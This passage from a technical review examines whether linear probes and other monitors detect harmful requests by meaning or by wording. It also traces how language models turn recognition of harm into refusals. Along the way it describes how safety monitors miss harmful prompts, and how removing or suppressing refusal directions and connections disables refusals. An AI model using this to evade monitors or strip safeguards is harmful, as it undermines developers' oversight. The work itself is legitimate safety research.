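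Mishra and colleagues offer a third, weaker argument. A linear probe at the template token beat the refusals by 8 points when trained on 100 examples of each class, but trailed them by 2.5 points with 2,000. They reason that more labels should improve a probe that reads a judgement of harm, but worsen one that reads a planned refusal by pulling it away from the plan. However, the larger training sets also contained many harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks. The probe became much better at passing harmless prompts with alarming words and worse on harmless jailbreak-style prompts, so the mix of training data could explain the decline.

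The template token holds more than the planned refusal. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the frozen probes at that token still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.981, even in models that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports something similar for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole reply gradually instead of writing it word by word. Before any words appeared, a harm classifier on the reply positions gave scores that did not simply match whether the model would refuse, although a tenth of the harmless prompts that the model went on to refuse scored above 0.917 out of 1.

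What a reader measures at the end of the prompt also depends on its training labels. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one reader to predict whether a request was harmful and another to predict whether the reply would be unsafe. For a request for violent material that Llama-3.1-8B refused, the first gave 0.998 and the second 0.069. Among harmful requests only, the second kind of reader predicted unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.973. It can evidently give developers early warning of an unsafe reply, but it forecasts the model's behaviour, so it will share the model's mistakes about harm.

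Karne attributed monitors and models missing the same requests to both responding to blunt wording. That explanation fits the instruction token, where the monitor's score is nearly independent of the model's decision. At the template token there is a more direct cause, because the monitor is partly measuring that decision.

### Two exceptions and what one of them costs

With 2,000 examples of each class, probes at the instruction token outperformed the text classifiers on two kinds of prompt. The first was harmful requests framed persuasively. In all 15 models, the linear probe separated these from harmless prompts better than the matching embedding classifier did, by 0.11 in AUROC. The models themselves refused only 5% of the persuasive prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement.

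The second was harmless prompts with alarming words. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on one kind of harmless prompt at a time and recalculated the gains. The table gives the median gain over the refusals, in percentage points.

| Monitor | All harmless prompts | Jailbreak-style only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, instruction token | −10 | −14 | −2 |
| Latent Guard, template token | +7 | +10 | +11 |
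| Linear probe, instruction token | −2 | −8 | +47 |
| Neural-network probe, instruction token | +2 | −3 | +49 |
| Embedding classifier, neural network | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +7 | +6 | +3 |

If the only harmless prompts were ones like the plan to assassinate procrastination, the probes would catch harmful prompts at a rate nearly 50 points higher than the refusals do. Both the probes and the embedding classifiers were trained on similar prompts, but the embedding classifiers gained only 3 points. The activations must therefore contain information about the harmlessness of these requests that is missing from the sentence embeddings or harder to extract from them.

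At the threshold that produced the 47-point gain, the linear probe wrongly flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused 4%. For example, the probe flagged a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, placed inside a fictitious system upgrade, that Qwen3-8B had answered.

The probe had learned to ignore alarming words but still reacted strongly to jailbreak framing. A model that judged requests only by what they ask for would not need harmless examples of either kind to learn to ignore these cues. But the probe may have reacted to the framing because a linear probe is too simple, or because its training data had far more examples with alarming words than with jailbreak framing.

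### Models that reason before they reply

Mishra and colleagues turned reasoning off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and Cao and colleagues did the same in the Qwen3 models they studied. When reasoning is on, a model writes a lot of text between the template token and its answer, and it could form or change its plan there.

Ri and colleagues found that a plan exists before the reasoning starts. In the four reasoning models they tested, a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted the final decision with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. The identity of that token predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations. When they probed different positions along the prompt, they found little sign of the decision until close to the end, where the signal rose sharply. This resembles the difference between instruction and template tokens in non-reasoning models.

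A model's early plan to refuse or comply can change. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, which Ri and colleagues also studied, can change whether the model refuses, in either direction. None of these studies applied the disagreement test to a model while it was reasoning, so we don't know whether the reading at the instruction token stays as independent of the decision when the decision can come hundreds of words later.

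## Whether probes read harm or wording

A harm probe that doesn't measure the planned refusal may still measure wording, because the harmful and harmless examples used to train it tend to differ in vocabulary, sentence form, length and punctuation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly measure wording.

### Word counts and harmless rewrites

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Each probe learned to separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of harmless ones, and accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Accuracy fell sharply on other collections. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca flagged only 7.5% of HarmBench's harmful prompts and 15.2% of AdvBench's. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were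 0% and 1.2%.

Sentence form probably explains part of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of commands. A probe that had learned to label questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do well on the training collections and miss nearly everything in AdvBench.

The researchers then trained a word-count classifier on the same collections, and it reached 84–100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Even a probe on the first layer, where the network has barely begun to combine words, scored 94–98%. The usual test is therefore too easy to show whether a probe detects harm or just words.

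To find out, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a request for a bomb recipe became a request for a bread recipe. GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the sentence patterns of the harmful originals. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

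| Model | Collection | Original | Harmless rewrite | Rewrite, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

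The rewrites are harmless, so 24% accuracy means the probe still flagged 76% of them. (The paper says in one place that a probe that detects harm should do badly on the rewrites, but the last column makes sense only if the correct answer is "harmless".) Across all the collections tested, the probes flagged 63–92% of the rewrites.

The recovery after rephrasing is good evidence that sentence patterns caused these false alarms. It also answers the objection that GPT-4o may have left some harm in the rewrites, since rephrasing would not have removed it. But the harmful originals were not rephrased in the same way. The probes missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections, so they may classify anything in an unfamiliar style as harmless, in which case the last column would make them look better than they are.

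Wang and colleagues also report that probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which they attribute to trigger words such as "kill". This result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of trigger words from that of prompt patterns, because XSTest's prompts are also short questions. Not all probes flag so many safe prompts. Kwon's flagged 12% of the same set, and some probes described below flagged almost none.

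### Pairs on the same topic

Replacing a bomb with bread in a request removes the harm but also changes the subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) keeps the subject and changes what the user wants done with it. In each pair, one request asks for something that would materially help to cause harm, and the other asks for legitimate work on the same material, such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. An invented example is a request to forge a clinic's letter, paired with a request to check one for signs of forgery.

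Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all 450 pairs by hand. Schwarz first reviewed the 70 pairs in the main set without knowing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful.

The main probe follows a method from Llorente-Saguer, described below. It scores a request by its projection onto a harm direction computed from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs. In the table, the broad test compares AdvBench's harmful prompts with XSTest's safe ones.

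| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (refusal removed) | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (refusal removed) | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

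The harmful request outscored its own partner in 83–93% of pairs, yet the thresholds flagged 69–99% of the harmless requests. Both can be true if the score depends on the topic as well as the requested action. Suppose a request on topic $i$ scores $t_i$, and asking for something harmful adds a fixed amount $a$:

$$s_i^{\text{harmless}} = t_i, \qquad s_i^{\text{harmful}} = t_i + a$$

The two requests in a pair share a topic, so its effect cancels out and the harmful request always scores higher. The effect does not cancel out when we compare requests from different pairs. If forged medical letters have $t = 7$, forged parking permits have $t = 3$, and $a = 2$, the scores are as follows.

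| Topic | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Medical letters | 7 | 9 |
| Parking permits | 3 | 5 |

A threshold of 4 catches both harmful requests but also flags the harmless request about medical letters. A threshold of 8 flags no harmless requests but misses the harmful one about the parking permit. A single threshold can work for every pair only if the topics' scores differ by less than $a$. The AUROC is only 0.75, although the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in both pairs.

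Schwarz didn't test this explanation directly, but one check supports it. Randomly swapping harmless partners among pairs in the same broad category lowered the share of pairs in the right order from 83–93% to 71–88%. Sharing an exact topic therefore makes the comparison easier, although for Qwen 2.5 32B the difference could be due to chance.

Part of the problem could be a badly placed threshold. This probe takes the highest value of each activation across all the tokens, which can rise but not fall as a request gets longer, and the requests in the main set run to 20–38 words. If length moved every score by the same amount, a new threshold would correct for it. Schwarz therefore also chose thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the two error rates was still 23–33%.

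Other probes trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Text classifiers based on word counts and trained on the same 200 prompts scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to guessing. The probes scored higher on the pairs, at 0.701–0.860, so they had captured something about the requested action that word counts had not.

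### What better training data recovers

When Schwarz trained probes directly on the matched pairs, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs, with an average error of 4–11%. These probes also scored 0.930–0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the requests.

But text classifiers trained on the same pairs scored 0.908–0.955, which means much of that information was available from the text. Some of it may come from how the language models that drafted the requests tend to word them. Some of it is probably legitimate, because the words that separate forging a letter from checking it describe the requested action, and a good judge of harm should use them. A high text baseline on matched pairs therefore doesn't prove that a probe has learned a shortcut, but it does mean the pairs can't show that the probe has learned anything deeper.

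Schwarz got more persuasive results without training on the pairs at all. The probe learned from 3,008 other requests in 43 categories, harmful and harmless, and used a different formula for the direction:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The term in brackets is the ordinary difference between averages. $\Sigma$ measures how much the activations vary among requests of the same class, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. If topic causes much of that variation, the reweighting should shrink the differences in $t$ that prevented a shared threshold from working.

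| Requests flagged, three models | Original probe | Probe with broader data and adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, main set | 94–100% | 94–97% |
| Harmless, main set | 81–99% | 16–26% |
| Harmful, other three sets | 88–100% | 81–91% |
| Harmless, other three sets | 62–100% | 5–14% |

The new probe also put all 70 main pairs in the right order for each model. It still flags 16–26% of legitimate requests, which is too many for most uses, but the original failure was evidently due more to the probe and its training data than to missing information in the activations. Schwarz changed the data, the formula and the way of reading activations together, so we can't credit the improvement to any one of them. The figures may also be slightly optimistic, because Schwarz chose this method for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well.

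Much more training data of this kind is now available. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, argue that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone. They took requests from 31 public collections, had Claude rewrite each one as a real person might type it, and paired it with a harmless request that kept as many of its words as possible. For example, they paired a request about printing banknotes with one about printing stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing in either the harmful or the harmless requests, and used them in the opposite kind in later pairs.

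On this dataset and five others, with up to a million labels each, probe error (1 minus the AUROC) fell steadily as model size increased. Probes can therefore detect the distinction more accurately in larger models, even when no single word reveals it. Combinations of words could still reveal it, so a text baseline would be useful here too.

Models can also tell harmful requests from harmless ones when asked. Wang and colleagues report that three models classified prompts as harmful or harmless with 96.5–100% accuracy, but they used the original collections, on which a classifier using word counts is nearly as accurate. In Schwarz's harder test, Qwen 2.5 32B had to say which request in a matched pair was more harmful, and it was right in both orders of presentation for 144 of 151 pairs. A probe on the same model ranked 132 of the 151 pairs correctly. This modest gap suggests that the simple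 probe didn't capture all the information the model could use to judge harm.

### Probes that generalise better

Llorente-Saguer reached a more favourable conclusion about probes. In 12 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, a harm direction fitted on 100 examples per class from AdvBench and Alpaca had an average AUROC of 0.982. It detected 80% of harmful prompts while flagging 1% of harmless ones. It also worked on harmful prompts from other collections.

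| Harmful prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

This result seems to directly contradict Wang and colleagues, whose probes missed most of HarmBench and AdvBench. Part of the difference is that they report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply even when harmful prompts still tend to score higher than harmless ones. The training data also matter, because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist of commands, so a probe can't separate them by treating questions as harmful.

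Llorente-Saguer also removed differences in final punctuation, a cue that many researchers may have missed. Every AdvBench prompt ended in punctuation and almost no Alpaca prompt did, which was enough to separate the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. But punctuation can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results, because none of the HarmBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's data ended with it.

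The last column is less impressive than it looks because its harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. A probe could separate AdvBench's commands from XSTest's questions without detecting harm. Kwon's probe was trained on the same two collections, and its score fell to 0.79 when both the harmful and harmless prompts came from XSTest. Schwarz's results show the same weakness in Llorente-Saguer's own method, which scored almost perfectly on the broad test and much lower when the topics matched.

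In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where many alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, and tested each one on a type of prompt left out of its training data. Tsatsos then trained probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which has toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

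| Base model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | OR-Bench harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15–0.20. On OR-Bench, the margin was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama, too small to rule out chance. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca prompts, so they were reacting to the appearance of harm rather than flagging everything unfamiliar. Some of the OR-Bench prompts they flagged may be borderline, since the benchmark's labels come from its own moderation process.

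The thresholds also failed to carry over. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage for probes in *Latent Safety Probes*, where their harm probes scored 0.873–0.886 on requests from an outside source, compared with 0.607 for a word-based classifier. Together with Schwarz's result, this makes it unlikely that all probes are just keyword detectors. But a word-based classifier is a weak baseline because it can't use words missing from its training set, while a language model has already learned which words have similar meanings. Mishra and colleagues' sentence-embedding classifiers also draw on learned similarities in meaning, and they matched the probes overall.

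### Commands and statements

Prompts matched for vocabulary and topic can still differ in grammatical form, which a probe might detect instead of harm. An informal experiment published on an online forum tested this with 20 sets of four prompts. Each set had a command and a statement with harmful content, and a command and a statement with neutral content. In a set about bombs and candles, the commands are requests for a tutorial on making one or the other, and the statements describe how people can make them.

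The author projected all 80 prompts onto a direction in each of nine models, from an 82-million-parameter model to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how much each factor mattered using partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

$SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the variation in the projections that the factor accounts for, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that neither factor nor their combination accounts for. The average was 0.638 for command versus statement and 0.083 for harmful versus neutral. When these figures are converted back into differences between averages, the gap between commands and statements is roughly four times the gap between harmful and neutral content.

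The direction came from 15 pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless requests. These pairs contrast declining with agreeing, so there is little reason to expect the direction to track how harmful a request is. This result is therefore not evidence that harm directions measure grammar.

The author also built a direction from harmful and neutral commands, and grammatical form dominated again, at 0.613 compared with 0.006 for content. This result is more relevant but hard to interpret. The direction was the first principal component of the differences between the paired prompts, the line along which those differences vary most. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is what all the harmful prompts have in common. If the author followed the standard procedure, this step may have removed most of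 the harm signal before the direction was computed.

The statements also contain no request. A model that judges requests should respond differently to a remark about how people make candles than to a demand for instructions, so some of the measured effect may be appropriate. A fairer test would give a probe the same harmful and harmless requests phrased as commands, questions and statements of what the user needs. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many probes would do badly on this test.

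### Controls for a harm probe

A probe needs to pass several checks before its score counts as evidence that a model recognises harm.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train word-count and sentence-embedding classifiers on the same prompts, and compare them with the probe on a new collection | The text alone gives away the label |
| Try to predict the label from punctuation, length or position in the dataset | A trivial feature gives away the label |
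| Take both the harmful and the harmless test prompts from the new collection | The probe identifies the collection |
| Make harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, and rephrase harmful ones without changing their meaning | The probe reacts to sentence patterns |
| Apply one threshold, fixed in advance, to matched pairs on many topics | The probe reacts to the topic |
| Put each request as a command, a question and a statement | The probe reacts to grammatical form |
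| Report false alarms separately for alarming words and attack signatures | The probe ignores one cue but not the other |
| Compare the probe with the model's own refusals at a matched false-alarm rate | The probe measures the planned refusal |
| Shuffle the training labels and train again | The probe can fit any labels at all |

Li and colleagues turned many of these checks into a formal list of eleven tests, and their data show why the routine ones matter. In one set of prompts, item numbers correlated with the labels. In another experiment, reply length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama. They fixed the numbering in a later study, which produced the results on outside requests described above.

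Changing the model's task before probing it can also help, but this leaves open whether the probe reads harm or wording. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that a probe transferred better to new datasets when the prompt also asked the model to classify the input. The gain remained when the instruction contained no attack vocabulary, so it did not depend on those words, but the paper does not claim that the probe reads true harmfulness.

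Even a probe that passed every check wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, because different directions can each detect harmful prompts well. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of reading the same layer, one using the highest value across the request's tokens and the other using the template token. The two resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, but each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9, even on activations read the other way. Deleting the template-token direction barely affected detection by the other method.

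Interventions can help show whether a probe relies on harm or wording, though a single method may not be enough. Li and colleagues estimated causal effects in three ways, and the largest effects differed by method in all four model families they tested.

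## How recognition of harm becomes a refusal inside the network

To show that refusals depend on the information a harm probe finds, researchers have to trace that information from where it first becomes readable to the words of the refusal, and change it along the way. Weng, He and colleagues did this in open models from three families in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026). They concluded that training strengthens the step from recognizing harm to refusing more than it strengthens the recognition.

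### Two kinds of block

Each layer of a language model contains two blocks that work in turn. The attention block copies information between tokens. In a request for a forged doctor's note, for example, it can bring "forged" into the activations for "note". The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's activations separately. Both blocks add an update to the activations and leave the rest in place:

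$$x_\ell' = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell' + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is a token's activations on entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention update and $m_\ell$ is the MLP update. Because the updates are added together, researchers can examine each block's contribution.

Weng and colleagues took two measurements for every block. To measure harm recognition, they trained a probe on the block's update and recorded the probe's AUROC. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful and harmless prompts of similar sentence structure. They trained the probe on 70 pairs and tested it on another 30.

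They called the other measurement refusal writing. It shows how far an update shifts the next-word scores towards refusal. The researchers converted the activations into scores for every possible next token, as if the network ended at that point. They then compared eight tokens that often open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", with eight that often open an answer, such as "sure" and "here":

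$$E(x) = \ln \sum_{r} e^{z_r(x)} - \ln \sum_{c} e^{z_c(x)}$$

$z_r$ and $z_c$ are the scores of the refusal and answer tokens. A block's refusal writing is $E$ after its update minus $E$ before it. Suppose an MLP block raises $E$ from −2 to 1 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1.5 on harmless ones. Its refusal writing is 3 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, and its harm-selective writing is the difference, 2.5. The researchers used this difference because a block that pushes all prompts equally towards refusal is not responding to harm. All figures below are for harm-selective writing.

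### Eighteen models before and after training

The main comparison covers 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the chat model that developers made from each. Harm was already decodable in the base models. In all 36 networks, attention updates separated harmful from harmless prompts with a higher average AUROC than MLP updates did, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Chat training did not systematically improve this separation in either attention or MLP blocks.

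Refusal writing did change. It rose in the MLP blocks of all 18 models and in the attention blocks of 12.

| Measure | Attention, base | Attention, chat | MLP, base | MLP, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing against refusal, relative to writing for it | 166% | 120% | 78% | 32% |
| Writing towards refusal, relative to random word lists | 0.77 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Share of positive writing in the last quarter of layers | – | – | 23% | 64% |

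Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Each block's writing is the change in $E$ across that block, so the blocks' writing adds up to the total change in $E$ from the first layer to the last. In a chat model, every prompt ends in the same template token, so it starts from the same $E$. The total must then equal the final gap in $E$ between harmful and harmless prompts. This gap is large in a model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so training a model to refuse selectively was bound to raise the total.

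The informative parts of the result are two things the arithmetic doesn't determine. The first is how the total divides between attention and MLP blocks. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP blocks contributed 12.3 and the attention blocks almost exactly zero. The second is that harm decodability stayed the same while refusal writing rose.

The division between attention and MLP blocks depends slightly on the word list. Weng and colleagues tried four lists on three models, and the MLP blocks wrote more than the attention blocks in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B with a list drawn from its own replies, where the attention blocks wrote 7.7 and the MLP blocks 7.2.

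A bigger concern is that the chat models received their usual chat formatting and the base models did not, so the researchers gave six pairs of models identical plain text.

| Model | MLP writing, base | MLP writing, chat | Last-quarter share, base | Last-quarter share, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
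| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

MLP writing still rose in all six models, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B. The last-quarter share rose in only two of them. The jump from 23% to 64% therefore seems to depend on the chat formatting as well as the training. Plain text is also an unusual input for a chat model, so the control may understate how concentrated the writing is in normal use.

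### Refusal writing in models that reason first

Weng and colleagues also tracked six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models during chain-of-thought reasoning. Harm stayed decodable throughout, though less clearly in the middle. MLP refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer, compared with 13.9 at the same point with reasoning switched off.

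The jump in $E$ when the answer begins more likely marks the point where the models express their decision than the point where they make it. $E$ compares words that open a reply, such as "Sure" and "Sorry", and a model is unlikely to write either in the middle of its reasoning, whether or not it will refuse. Ri and colleagues could already predict the final decision fairly well from the first token of the reasoning.

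### Swapping updates between prompts

To test whether the attention updates cause the refusal writing, Weng and colleagues used patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one prompt into its processing of another. They ran a model on a harmless prompt and, at a few chosen layers, replaced the attention updates with those from the matching harmful prompt, only at the last token before the answer. If the attention updates carry information that leads to refusal, $E$ should rise.

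They then repeated the swap while holding the MLP updates in certain later layers at their original, harmless values. Suppose $E$ is normally −4, rises to 1 after the swap, and rises only to −3 when the swap is repeated with the MLP updates held. Holding the updates cut the increase from 5 to 1, so it blocked 80% of the swap's effect.

| Model, reasoning off | Effect blocked | Harmless prompts refused, of 100 | After the swap | Swap with MLP updates held |
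|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the swap made the model refuse more harmless prompts, and holding the later MLP updates undid most of this increase. Holding any later updates might interfere with the swap, so the researchers also held the attention updates at the same layers, using 50 pairs they had set aside. This removed at most 19% of the effect and increased it in two models, while holding the MLP updates removed 27–83% on the same pairs.

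The particular MLP layers matter less than the type of block. In Gemma-4-12B, a random set of later MLP layers blocked 74% of the effect, almost as much as the chosen ones. In Qwen3-8B, the random layers blocked 30%, less than half as much. Many MLP blocks therefore seem to help turn recognition of harm into refusal, at least in Gemma.

The evidence is much weaker for models that reason before answering. With reasoning on, the swap changed the number of refused harmless prompts by at most two in a hundred in all three models tested. The model had already written its reasoning before the swap, and that text may have kept the decision from changing, as it sometimes did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

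### What information the refusal uses

Swapping a whole update transfers everything in it, including topic and wording. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson used a narrower swap to test whether refusal depends on a model's moral knowledge in general or only on its sense of harm.

Reblitz-Richardson first compared a model's activations on moral and neutral text, such as a story in which someone returns extra change and one in which they merely count it. The differences gave a set of moral directions. The main experiment, on Olmo 3 7B, used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. It swapped the activations within each pair, first completely and then only along the moral directions, and measured how much of the complete swap's effect the partial swap produced. The table shows the results for two measures, refusal and whether the model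 is about to approve or disapprove of an action.

| Part swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 5% | 3% |
| 3 moral directions | 46% | 27% |
| 8 moral directions | 59% | 22% |
| 16 moral directions | 66% | 24% |
| Harm direction only | – | 33% |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. The harm direction alone affected refusal at least as much as all 16 together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model uses harm and little other moral information.

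The conclusion is plausible but less secure than it appears from the table. A direct test of the gap between judgement and refusal, with 42 pairs, could not rule out a gap of zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed. After the harm component was removed from the moral directions, swapping them still had about half the effect of the full moral swap, though an effect that small was near the limit of what the experiment could detect. Both results can hold because the harm direction lies partly outside the moral directions. So harm may account for most of the moral information that refusal uses, but the share could be closer to half.

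About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. That remainder could include further information about harm, but also topic and vocabulary. In one illustrative pair, the first request is for help embezzling from an employer without getting caught, and the second is for help managing the employer's money honestly and keeping clean records. The requests share a structure, but only the first contains alarming language.

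Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions carried 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while harm alone carried 59%. Removing the refusal direction cut Llama's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, but cut Olmo's only from 75% to 73%. Refusal therefore seems to share much more with moral judgement in Llama than in Olmo. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a firm conclusion. For GPT-OSS-20B, the only evidence that refusal uses harm is a correlation between directions.

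Reblitz-Richardson also measured which blocks push the activations along the refusal direction. Attention blocks supplied most of the push, while MLP blocks supplied 38% in Olmo and 30% in Llama. The seemingly contradictory result from Weng and colleagues comes from a different measurement, which covers the whole network and scores actual words, whereas the Olmo measurement was taken at layer 16 of 32. Both results make sense if attention blocks do much to set up a refusal midway through the network, and later MLP blocks turn it into "sorry" and "cannot".

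Many components contribute to a refusal, but they make up a small part of the network. In Olmo, the ten most important attention heads (parallel parts of an attention block) supplied 45% of the attention contribution, and the top 67 supplied 80%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) scored 260,956 connections that could carry a refusal signal and found that 699 of them, or 0.27%, were enough to rebuild nearly all of the signal at layer 15. In a separate test on 64 harmful prompts, disabling the 3,000 highest-scoring connections cut refusals from 94% to 20%.

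### From harm features to refusal features

A single harm direction averages over fraud, violence and every other kind of harm. A sparse autoencoder gives more detail. This small network learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to something a person can name, such as weapons or apologies.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they looked for features close to the refusal direction that also had a large estimated effect on whether the reply began like a refusal. They treated the features found in all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest, which were specific to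 some categories, as harm features.

They then reversed the harm features by multiplying their activity by −3 and measured the effect on the refusal features at the end of the prompt.

| Model | Features reversed | Fall in refusal-feature activity | Fall in probability of the refusal's first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
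| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

The result supports a path from harm features to refusal features. General disturbance of the network doesn't explain it, because the random sets were 100 times larger than the harm sets. But the researchers had selected the harm features for their closeness to refusal and their effect on it, which the random features lacked, so some of the difference came from the selection. A feature that appears only for drug requests could also be a refusal feature for drugs, with no separate role in recognising harm. Finally, the intervention gave features negative values, which they never have in ordinary use, so it has the same weakness as strong steering.

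Anthropic's circuit tracing shows more of the steps, one prompt at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. They built a substitute for its MLP blocks out of 30 million features, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word. The resulting map describes the substitute, so they checked it by suppressing features in the real model.

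When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these features activate others for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those lead to features for harmful requests in general, and then to the "I" that opens most of Claude's refusals. Across a wider set of prompts, Lindsey and colleagues also found that features for particular dangerous concepts feed into general "harmful request" features.

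The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why attention moves the information it does. That gap is serious if harm first becomes readable in the attention blocks.

### Where the path fails

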